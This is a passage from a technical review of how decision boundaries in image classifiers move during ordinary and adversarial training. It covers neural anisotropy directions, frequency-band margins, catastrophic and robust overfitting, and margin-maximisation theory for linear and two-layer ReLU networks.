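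The switch occurred between separate networks, each trained on a slightly different dataset and measured after training, so it does not show that a single network abruptly switches features during training. A network with ε = 0.6 might use u₁ from the first epoch, or it might begin with u₂ and change later. Measuring the margins along u₁ and u₂ at successive checkpoints would easily distinguish these cases, since both directions are known.

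### Directions that the architecture favours

In the same year, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, found that the architecture itself makes some directions easier to use. They created datasets of 32-by-32 greyscale images that differed only in the direction v of the single feature:

x = εyv + w,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and w is Gaussian noise at right angles to v. Every version has the same amount of information, and a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. The group set ε to 1 and the standard deviation of the noise to 3, and used one wave pattern after another as v. They trained each network for 20 epochs on 10,000 images.

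Networks including DenseNet, VGG and ResNet fitted nearly all the training images, but for many choices of v they classified new images poorly. Logistic regression did better. With less noise, the number of updates needed to reach a low training loss also varied greatly with v. A network may therefore form a boundary along one direction later than along another, even if the features are equally simple and informative.

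The group traced much of this preference to pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values. For example, averaging pairs of neighbours turns the alternating pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 into zeros, so any feature carried by that pattern is lost. Removing the pooling layers made accuracy much more even across frequencies but also gave the networks more capacity to overfit.

Pooling can slow learning even when it does not destroy the feature. The group analysed an idealised linear network in which pooling multiplies the wave with frequency ℓ by m[ℓ]. They argue that the speed of learning depends on the ratio

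ζ(ℓ) = ε²m[ℓ]² / (σ² max m²),

which compares how strongly the feature and the noise curve the loss. Training is fast when the ratio is well above 1 and slow when it is near or below 1. With ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, a feature at the frequency that pooling preserves best has a ratio of 4. If pooling reduces the feature's wave to a tenth of that strength, the ratio is 0.04.

To find an architecture's preferred directions without training it, the group drew many random sets of initial weights θ, computed the gradient of the output with respect to the input for each, and averaged the products:

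C = E_θ[∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ].

The group estimated the neural anisotropy directions as the eigenvectors of C, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. An untrained network's output changes most steeply, on average, along the first direction. When the group used these directions for v in the artificial datasets, test accuracy fell steadily from the early directions to the late ones.

An untrained network's boundary should already be closer along the early directions, because the linear estimate of the margin along a unit vector v is |f(x)| / |v·∇ₓf|. A directional profile measured at epoch 20 should therefore be compared with one measured before training. Without that comparison, a researcher might mistake a small margin that was there from the start for evidence of a learned feature.

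The group also tested the directions on CIFAR-10 by adding a small artificial signal to every training image that was enough to identify its class. They placed the signal along different directions in different runs and left it out of the test images. When it lay along the earliest directions, a ResNet-18 had very low test accuracy, presumably because it had learned the signal and ignored most of what makes the images recognisable. When it lay along the last directions, the network classified test images almost as well as usual. The group proposes that networks use the features along early directions first and stop once these are enough to separate the training data.

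They then reversed each image's components along these directions, much as in the frequency-swapping experiment. The networks still fitted nearly all the training images, but their test accuracy was considerably lower than on the originals. Swapping the DCT frequencies had lowered test accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10. How much better an architecture does on the original data depends on which directions are swapped, so the small drops in *Hold me tight!* don't rule out a strong architectural influence.

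The two papers are compatible. The data limit which directions a network can use to predict labels, and the architecture affects which of them it uses and how soon. But the experiments in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* mostly measure accuracy rather than margins, and mostly use data whose classes are fully separable. The paper leaves the role of these directions during training to future work. The datasets described in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) are well suited to such a study. They combine two sources of information that can each identify the class. One lies along a chosen anisotropy direction, so a researcher can vary how well it matches the architecture.

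### A fixed amount of noise at each frequency

The 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cites *Hold me tight!* and *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) as works on tracking networks with adversarial perturbations. *A Fourier Perspective* compared the sensitivity of finished networks to different frequencies, so its results do not show how that sensitivity developed.

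Yin and colleagues added a single wave of fixed ℓ2 length to each image and recorded how often the network was then wrong. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with waves of ℓ2 length 4, an ordinary Wide ResNet was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. So was an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with waves of ℓ2 length 15.7. This seems to contradict the introduction to Modas's *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), which describes image classifiers as more sensitive to small changes at low frequencies than at high ones.

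The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. A directional margin is the length of the shortest combination of waves in a band that reaches the boundary, which an attack finds separately for each image. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time with a random sign, so they measured typical sensitivity to a large change rather than the distance to the nearest boundary. Their changes on CIFAR-10 had a length of 4, many times the distance at which Paiton and colleagues found the boundary of an ordinary network. A network can be equally close to the boundary in two bands and still make more errors in one of them under changes this large.

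For ImageNet, the two groups also used "high frequency" differently. The published error map covers the 63 by 63 lowest frequencies, up to 31 cycles across the image, which is roughly the lowest 28% of the range in the DCT profile. The ResNet-50 could therefore be sensitive over most of the map and still have the large margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found at the upper end of their range.

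In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images and found that accuracy could exceed 50% even when the remaining high-frequency detail was almost invisible to people. So ImageNet, like MNIST in the high-pass experiment, has useful information at high frequencies.

### From causes to timing

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep networks create boundaries only where they identify discriminative features in the training data. Their swapping and filtering experiments support a causal link, because changing the data changed the directional margins in the expected way. A study that only measured existing networks could not have ruled out that the architecture or the optimiser produced these margins.

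The evidence does not fully support the word "only". In the artificial data, chance correlations in the training set were enough to give the network boundaries in the noise directions, at a median distance of 12.36, although the noise carried no information about new points. On real images, there is no sharp line between such a boundary and one that reflects a weak feature. A practical test is to remove the suspected feature from the training data, retrain, and check whether the margin in that feature's subspace increases more than in other subspaces of the same size.

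Most of the published profiles also come from networks at the end of training, when they had fitted their training data almost perfectly, so they can't show whether the low-frequency boundaries on ImageNet formed before the high-frequency ones, or whether the profile on CIFAR-10 was even from the beginning. The fine-tuning experiments follow a network over time, but they begin with one that has already learned both kinds of feature, and recovering a forgotten boundary may be faster than forming it for the first time.

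A study of timing would have to distinguish a change in features from a movement of the whole boundary. For a linear classifier, the unrestricted distance d and the margins d_j in a complete set of perpendicular subspaces satisfy Σ(d/d_j)² = 1, so each term is the share of the weights' squared length in that subspace. In the two-value example, the shares go from 100% and 0% to 50% and 50% when the second value comes into use, and they stay there when the bias changes. For a deep network the terms need not add up to 1, but comparing them between checkpoints would still show whether the boundary had moved closer in one band or in all of them.

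## Adversarial training: boundaries that retreat, and robustness that collapses

Ordinary training can leave the boundary very close to an image that the network classifies with confidence. Adversarial training penalises this by perturbing the training images at each step to raise the network's loss, then updating the weights on the perturbed images. The boundary usually ends up much farther from the data, but it doesn't move equally far from all images or in all directions. With the version of the method that needs the least compute, most of the gain can disappear within a hundred updates.

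### The min-max objective

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, state the goal of adversarial training as

min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on image x_i, with label y_i, by changing each pixel value by at most ε. The outer minimum is the lowest sum of these losses that any choice of weights θ can achieve. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack. Single-step training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which sets δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Multi-step training uses PGD, which computes a new gradient at each step. With N attack steps, each update needs N + 1 gradient computations, so single-step training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and ten-step training about eleven times as much.

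For a linear classifier, a single step finds the exact maximum loss. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20. The worst change of size 1 lowers both coordinates by 1, which leaves a score of 13. In general, the worst change of size ε leaves a score of ‖w‖₁(d − ε), where d is the ℓ∞ distance from the image to the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten lowers the loss if d is larger than ε, as in ordinary training, but raises it if d is smaller than ε, because the remaining score is then negative. In that case, gradient descent can lower the loss on that image only by moving the boundary.

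The objective can also make a classifier stop using a feature. Suppose that every image of one class is at (2, 0.1) and every image of the other at (−2, −0.1), and that the classifier has positive weights w₁ and w₂ and no bias. Without an attack, the score for the first class is 2w₁ + 0.1w₂, so both weights help. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduces it to 1.5w₁ − 0.4w₂. The second weight now lowers the score, so training drives it to zero, and after that no change to the second value alone can reach the boundary.

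### Where the boundary retreats

In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar effect in deep networks. They measured directional margins in networks trained against ℓ2 PGD attacks, using the same frequency bands as for ordinary networks.

| Dataset and network | ℓ2 limit on the attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
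| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Adversarially trained networks had much larger margins than ordinary ones, and on all three datasets the margins grew most at high frequencies. This growth is most informative about features on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network's margins were fairly even across frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones, so it must have ignored features that the ordinary network used. On MNIST and ImageNet, the growth by itself is weak evidence about features, because ordinary networks already had their largest margins at high frequencies and doubling every margin would also have produced the largest gain there.

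The group recorded the energy, or squared length, of the training perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images per epoch and found hardly any at high frequencies throughout training. The boundary therefore retreated most in directions where training barely moved the images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this with their artificial dataset, where a small shift along one feature made a network stop using another. The linear example suggests a simpler explanation. Once a classifier ignores a feature, the attack gains nothing by perturbing it, so the perturbations no longer include it. Measuring both energy and margins every few updates during the first epoch would help separate the two explanations, because in the linear example the attack does perturb the weak feature until its weight reaches zero.

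Swapping low and high frequencies in the CIFAR-10 images moved the energy of the perturbations to high frequencies and the largest margins to low ones. The pattern therefore follows the content of the images, but the architecture also matters. The swap reduced the adversarial accuracy of the DenseNet-121 from 54.86% to 42.32%, even though the group adjusted the attack to allow the same set of changes. An ordinary DenseNet-121 lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy from the same swap.

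Perturbing a few training images is enough to move the boundary near them. The group took a ResNet-18 with 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 randomly chosen training images with copies that DeepFool had pushed across the boundary, and continued training with the original labels. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much farther from the 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified training images. The boundary near an image thus depends heavily on that image's exact position, which may be why adversarial training has to perturb the whole training set.

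### Images that lose margin during adversarial training

Adversarial training can improve robustness on average while moving the decision boundary closer to some images. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used their formula for the boundary's speed to count how often this happens. They applied one update of ten-step adversarial training at ε = 8/255 to each of two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and measured the boundary's speed relative to every correctly classified image in the batch. Before the update, one network had received only ordinary training and had 85% accuracy and no robustness to PGD. The other had been adversarially trained and had 75% accuracy and 42% adversarial accuracy.

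Among the images within 8/255 of the boundary, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second. The update was computed on these vulnerable images. However, the count covers one batch and one update per network and treats small and large movements alike, so it doesn't show how many images lose margin over a whole run.

Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DyART, that works on the margins directly. It adds a cost to the ordinary loss for each image with margin R below a threshold r₀:

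h(R) = e^(−αR) / α.

The cost falls as the margin grows, and it falls fastest when the margin is small, so an update gains most by moving the boundary away from the closest images. The gradient of this cost follows from the speed formula. For an ℓ∞ margin, it is

∇_θ h(R) = (h′(R) / ‖∇ₓφ‖₁) ∇_θφ,

where φ is the correct class's lead and its derivatives are taken at the nearest boundary point. Finding that point is slow because the search has to consider every other class separately. DyART therefore replaces the largest rival logit with a smooth approximation that is never smaller. The resulting "soft" boundary is never farther from the image than the real one, so a gain in soft margin is a guaranteed minimum for the real margin.

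With the published CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the exponential favours small margins only slightly. If the margins are on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, as the threshold suggests, an image on the boundary gets about 1.2 times the weight of one at the threshold. Most of the priority given to small margins probably comes from the threshold, which excludes images with larger margins.

Most images had margins below 4/255 in the network with ordinary training. One update of standard adversarial training moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of these images, while one DyART update moved it closer to 15.3%. The gains after full training were smaller. The table gives results for a large network (WideResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

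| Method | Accuracy without attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART outperformed standard adversarial training at every ε but did worse than TRADES at 16/255. It halved harmful movements in one batch but gained only 1.5 percentage points at 8/255, so conflicts between images probably explain only part of the remaining vulnerability.

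### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, a network can become fairly robust over the first epochs, then lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch, while still resisting the single-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Small details of the training attack made a large difference to their CIFAR-10 networks, which were all trained at ε = 8/255 and evaluated using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

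| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

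In both failed runs, the attack changed every pixel value by exactly 8/255, except where limits on valid pixel values prevented it. Such perturbations lie at the corners of the allowed box. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network overfits to this restricted set, and that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD but moving every final perturbation to a corner of the box. The networks didn't collapse, and their adversarial accuracy of 50.64% was almost identical to the 50.48% from ordinary PGD training, so corner perturbations don't cause collapse by themselves.

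They proposed instead that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter. For a step of size α and an image with D pixel values, the root-mean-square ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

√D · √(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3).

At α = 10/255, this is 89% of the length from a plain FGSM step, and at 16/255 it is 100%, which fits the collapse in the table. With early stopping, FGSM without a random start reached 45.35% adversarial accuracy using a step of 7/255 and 36.35% using the full step, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start. Random starts raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but adversarial accuracy was still 0% at 10/255.

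Length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation, which gets worse farther from the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how good this approximation was with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point in the box around it. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped sharply at the same time. Until then, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had maximized the loss almost as well as PGD's many steps.

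Linearity drops sharply at the same moment robustness collapses, so we can't tell from timing alone whether lost linearity causes the collapse or results from it. Intervening on gradient alignment gives stronger evidence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a term called GradAlign to the loss, which rewards high alignment, and report that it prevents the collapse, including at larger ε. They also produced catastrophic overfitting in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it can occur without a deep network.

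FGSM training can miss nearby adversarial examples when the decision boundary is bent. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 − 6t(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the full FGSM step taken from the original image. The lead is 1 at both ends of the step but negative for t between 0.21 and 0.79. Training checks only the end of the step, so it misses these errors, even though the boundary is only about a fifth of a step from the image. Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee called this boundary distortion in 2021. They attributed it to training only on perturbations of the maximum size, and proposed checking smaller steps as well. This fits the gradient-alignment account, because the lead can fall and rise again in this way only if the network is nonlinear within the box.

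*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few appear before robustness collapses, which suggests that the distortion starts around individual images. The paper proposes penalizing changes in these examples and reports that this eliminates catastrophic overfitting.

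None of this explains why the network bends its boundary. To investigate, Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, Pau de Jorge and colleagues modified natural images by adding an artificial feature that helps identify the class but is too weak to support robust classification alone. Single-step training collapsed at smaller values of ε on these images than on the originals. This supports the explanation that the network becomes nonlinear to use easy, fragile information alongside robust features. The experiment shows that such information can trigger a collapse, but not that it does so in every ordinary run.

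### The collapse from batch to batch

Checkpoints saved once per epoch are too far apart to show how the collapse unfolds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved checkpoints every 100 batches while training a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Within one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. In another run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the steepest part of the fall took 75 batches.

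Shortly before robustness fell, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. None of the statistics Pan recorded once per epoch was a consistent warning sign.

Robustness also didn't collapse for all images at once. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of those that were robust at first became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images whose correct class had a small lead at the start tended to become vulnerable first. The order was moderately similar in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

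The choice of attack could reverse the apparent trend. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. A study that tracked robustness with the weaker three-step attack would have reported a large improvement.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, to which each update contributes 0.05%. The averaged network retained 44% to 46% adversarial accuracy through the same collapse, though it performed at chance level until Pan recomputed the stored statistics of its batch normalisation layers. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that the training loss does almost nothing to counteract the drift that destroys robustness.

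The path may be less flat than this suggests. Pan's training used label smoothing, which trains the network to give wrong classes some probability. With the stated setting of 0.4 and ten classes, the loss is still about 1.5 for a perfect fit and 2.3 for a uniform guess. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change in loss is roughly a sixth of the gap between those two values.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. This doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan applied it to a stronger single-step method that encourages similar logits for the original and perturbed versions of each image. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, while none of four collapsed with resets enabled, and the latter averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.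 But three of those four never triggered a reset, so the evidence that resets help comes mainly from one random seed. With that seed, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy and a threshold of 10 points to 7.94%. Pan also notes that adding measurements during training changes the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse, which complicates any study of checkpoints.

Other recent remedies change the attack. *SORA* (2026), a method for fast adversarial training, lists approaches that add random noise or adjust the step size during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the attack. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, this method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

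In Pan's comparison of existing methods, plain FGSM reached 37.28%, GradAlign 47.99% and the best earlier single-step method 50.10%, even though all could use their best validation checkpoint. Multi-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49%. Success on CIFAR-10 doesn't always carry over to other datasets. A version of the penalty on abnormal examples reached 47.38% on CIFAR-10 but averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points between runs, which suggests that some runs still collapsed.

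### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training can also fail, but more gradually. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that robustness on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, even as robustness on training images continues to improve. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it doesn't depend on a weak training attack, and the gains in robustness on training images are real.

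According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the decline begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with ε of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at larger ε and relatively mild at 2/255.

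One explanation is memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that networks memorise training images they cannot classify robustly from general features. An adversarially trained network has to extend each memorised label over the whole box around its image. Larger boxes would then distort the boundary near more test images, which would fit the effect of ε. This memorisation resembles that of random labels, except that the labels here can be correct. *Does Order Matter* (2026) points to a related cause, which is that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple data.

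Early stopping and weight averaging both help, but only partly. The table gives AutoAttack results for multi-step training at ε = 8/255, from Pan's comparison.

| Dataset | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.44% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.04% | 19.77% |

These gains don't measure robust overfitting directly, because averaging can also improve a network that hasn't overfitted. Comparing the best and final checkpoints of the same run would measure it directly. These studies also measure the decline by adversarial accuracy at a fixed ε, which doesn't show whether the boundary moves closer to most test images or only to those whose margins were already close to ε. Measuring each image's margin at both checkpoints would show this.

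### Flatter boundaries and more complex ones

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter near images. In 2022, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones concluded in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* that robust networks have more complex boundaries, which appears to conflict with that finding. They defined complexity as the number of flat pieces needed to form a boundary, and tested for it indirectly.

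For each training image, they found as many nearest neighbours in another class as the image has pixel values. They then found the weighted average of those neighbours that lies closest to the image. If all the neighbours are on one side of a flat boundary, every weighted average of them is on that side too. So if a network classifies the neighbours correctly but assigns the average to the original image's class, the boundary between them must have at least two flat pieces.

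The test matters most when the average is very close to the original image. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 2.751 in the ℓ2 norm. Kienitz and colleagues selected the 132 averages that were less than half this distance from their original image, the closest at 0.578. They compared thirteen published robust networks with copies of the same architectures that they retrained in the ordinary way. In the four pairs reported in the main text, the robust networks assigned 79% to 94% of the averages to the original image's class, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary networks.

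This supports the claim of greater complexity only if the robust networks also classify the relevant neighbours correctly. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy, so these networks may misclassify some neighbours, and then one flat piece could be enough. The ordinary networks also passed the test for at least half of the averages. Because the robust networks have larger margins, we would expect them to keep the original answer more often at such short distances, whatever the overall shape of their boundaries.

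The result, if it holds, is compatible with the finding about curvature. Curvature measures how sharply the boundary bends at one point, while the number of flat pieces depends on how often the boundary has to change direction to separate the data. Enlarging a wavy line tenfold reduces its curvature to a tenth but leaves the number of bends unchanged. A robust boundary could therefore bend more gently near each image and still need more flat pieces to separate the classes.

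Kienitz and colleagues also warn that a large ε can create misleading training examples. Most of the averages they inspected were blurred images with no recognisable object, so training a network to give them the original label amounts to adding label noise. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a larger set of 26,608 averages. Each was less than half as far from its original image as the nearest image of another class. Adding these averages to the training set with the original labels reduced test accuracy but not training accuracy. An attack at ε = 8/255 could move an image the distance to the closest average by changing about 340 of its 1,024 pixels. It would produce the same kind of noise only if it moved the image towards the average, and the experiment didn't test whether attacks do this.

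## Small networks in which the boundary's motion can be proved

Theorists can prove where training will leave the decision boundary, and how fast it gets there, for linear classifiers and some very small networks, but not for deep image classifiers. These proofs don't rely on adversarial attacks. Depending on the network and the data, long training can push the boundary as far from the training points as possible or leave it much closer than necessary.

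### Linear classifiers

Once a linear classifier classifies all its training points correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights, which doesn't move the boundary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights meanwhile approaches the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. The proof covers the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes) and any data that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. The result holds for any starting point, provided the step size is small enough.

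The boundary moves this way because the nearest points come to dominate the updates. A correctly classified point with score s affects the weight update with a strength of about e^(−s). If two points have scores of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times as much effect as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000.

After t steps, the weights are

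w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a score of at least 1 in favour of its own class, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The remainder tilts the boundary away from the best direction, and its influence fades only because the other term grows. The gap between the nearest point's distance and the largest possible distance therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/log t.

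This is slow. The logarithm of 1,000,000 is twice the logarithm of 1,000, so the error at step 1,000 takes until about step 1,000,000 to halve, and until about step 10¹² to halve again. The loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, so it falls a thousandfold between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, while the error only halves. A training loss near zero therefore doesn't mean that the boundary has settled.

Larger steps can speed this up. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) proved that steps which compensate for the shrinking gradient improve the rate to log t / √t for linear models with an exponential loss. At that rate, the error at step 1,000,000 would halve by about step 5,000,000.

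The optimiser also matters. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs on a small two-dimensional dataset. A bias term also changes the result slightly. If it is trained like any other weight, gradient descent favours a small bias as well as small weights, so the final boundary may not be the one farthest from the data.

The group also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts that validation loss can rise while error falls, because growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. The group did not measure how far the network's boundary was from the images, so the experiment does not show that the boundary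 moved as the theory predicts.

### The normalised margin

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies every output by c^L, for some fixed L. They call such networks homogeneous. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms is an example. Let q_n be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival on training point n, measured in logits, and let θ be all the weights. The normalised margin is

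γ̄(θ) = min_n q_n(θ) / ‖θ‖^L.

Dividing by ‖θ‖^L cancels the effect of scaling the weights, so the normalised margin can rise only if the weights change direction. Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of this margin never falls once the training loss is below a threshold that guarantees 100% training accuracy. The smoothed version replaces the smallest lead with a quantity computed from the loss, and the two versions converge as training continues.

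The direction of the weights approaches that of networks satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the normalised margin. Every network with the largest possible normalised margin satisfies these conditions, but networks with smaller margins can too, so training may not reach the maximum.

For a linear classifier without a bias, the normalised margin is the distance from the nearest training point to the boundary, but this isn't true of deeper networks. If changing the input by length 1 can change the normalised network's lead by at most β, then the distance from a training point to the boundary is at least its normalised lead divided by β. Training can raise both the normalised lead and β, so a rising normalised margin doesn't guarantee that the boundary is moving away from the training points.

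An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. It has 16 breeds of cat and 16 breeds of dog in a 100-dimensional space. The examples of each breed lie close to a centre on that breed's own axis, 10 units from the origin. A two-layer ReLU network can tell cats from dogs with two hidden neurons, by adding up the 16 cat coordinates and subtracting the 16 dog coordinates. Another network can do it with one neuron for each breed, which responds only when that breed's coordinate exceeds 5. The table compares the two networks when their weights are just large enough to give every centre a lead of 1.

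| Network | ‖θ‖² | Normalised margin | Distance from each centre to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums over all breeds | 2.3 | 0.44 | 1.77 |
| One neuron per breed | 65 | 0.015 | 5 |

The summing network has about 29 times the normalised margin of the other, but its boundary is almost three times as close. Its weights can be small because all the breeds share the same two neurons, but this sharing also makes it fragile. Lowering every cat coordinate by 0.3125 and raising every dog coordinate by the same amount, a change with a total length of only 1.77, brings any cat's score from 10 to 0.

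### Ten thousand epochs on MNIST

The normalised margin and the distance to the boundary can still rise together in practice. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network without biases on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that increased as the loss fell. They measured robustness at five checkpoints with the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
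|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

On training images, adversarial accuracy rose from each checkpoint to the next for ε below about 0.3. At larger ε, it rose through epoch 935, but in some ranges it improved little or not at all over the last 9,000 epochs. On test images, the curves for the five checkpoints were almost indistinguishable for ε below about 0.2. Above that, adversarial accuracy rose over the first four checkpoints, and the final network was clearly more robust than the first.

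The normalised margin grew 21-fold, but robustness did not grow as much. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's sensitivity to its input, β, also changed during training. They found the same pattern when they varied the attack's settings, which is some evidence against gradient masking, though testing with a different attack would have been stronger evidence.

Mickisch and colleagues found the opposite trend on MNIST, where the boundary moved slightly closer after the first epoch. The two results may describe different periods of training, because Lyu and Li's first checkpoint came when the network had already fitted every training image, and they then trained it for far longer. Their learning rate also matters. With a constant rate of 0.01, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs, while with the increasing rate it reached that level before epoch 935.

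### Training that ends with a close boundary

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that maximising the normalised margin can lead to a boundary like the summing network's. They studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained with a logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The m training points lie √d from the origin in a space of d dimensions and are nearly at right angles to one another. Specifically, m can be at most

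(d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different points. The breed centres satisfy this condition, since p is 0 and the formula allows 33 points.

Under these assumptions, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions has a single perturbation that flips the network's prediction on every training point when it is subtracted from the points in one class and added to those in the other. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)), where c is the smaller class's share of the points. For points drawn at random from the sphere, with m close to √d, this bound is about d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 10, while √d is 100.

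Vardi and colleagues constructed a much more robust network for the same data, with one neuron for each training point. They proved that flipping its classification of any training point requires changing the input by a distance proportional to √d. Training therefore fails to find a robust network that the architecture can represent.

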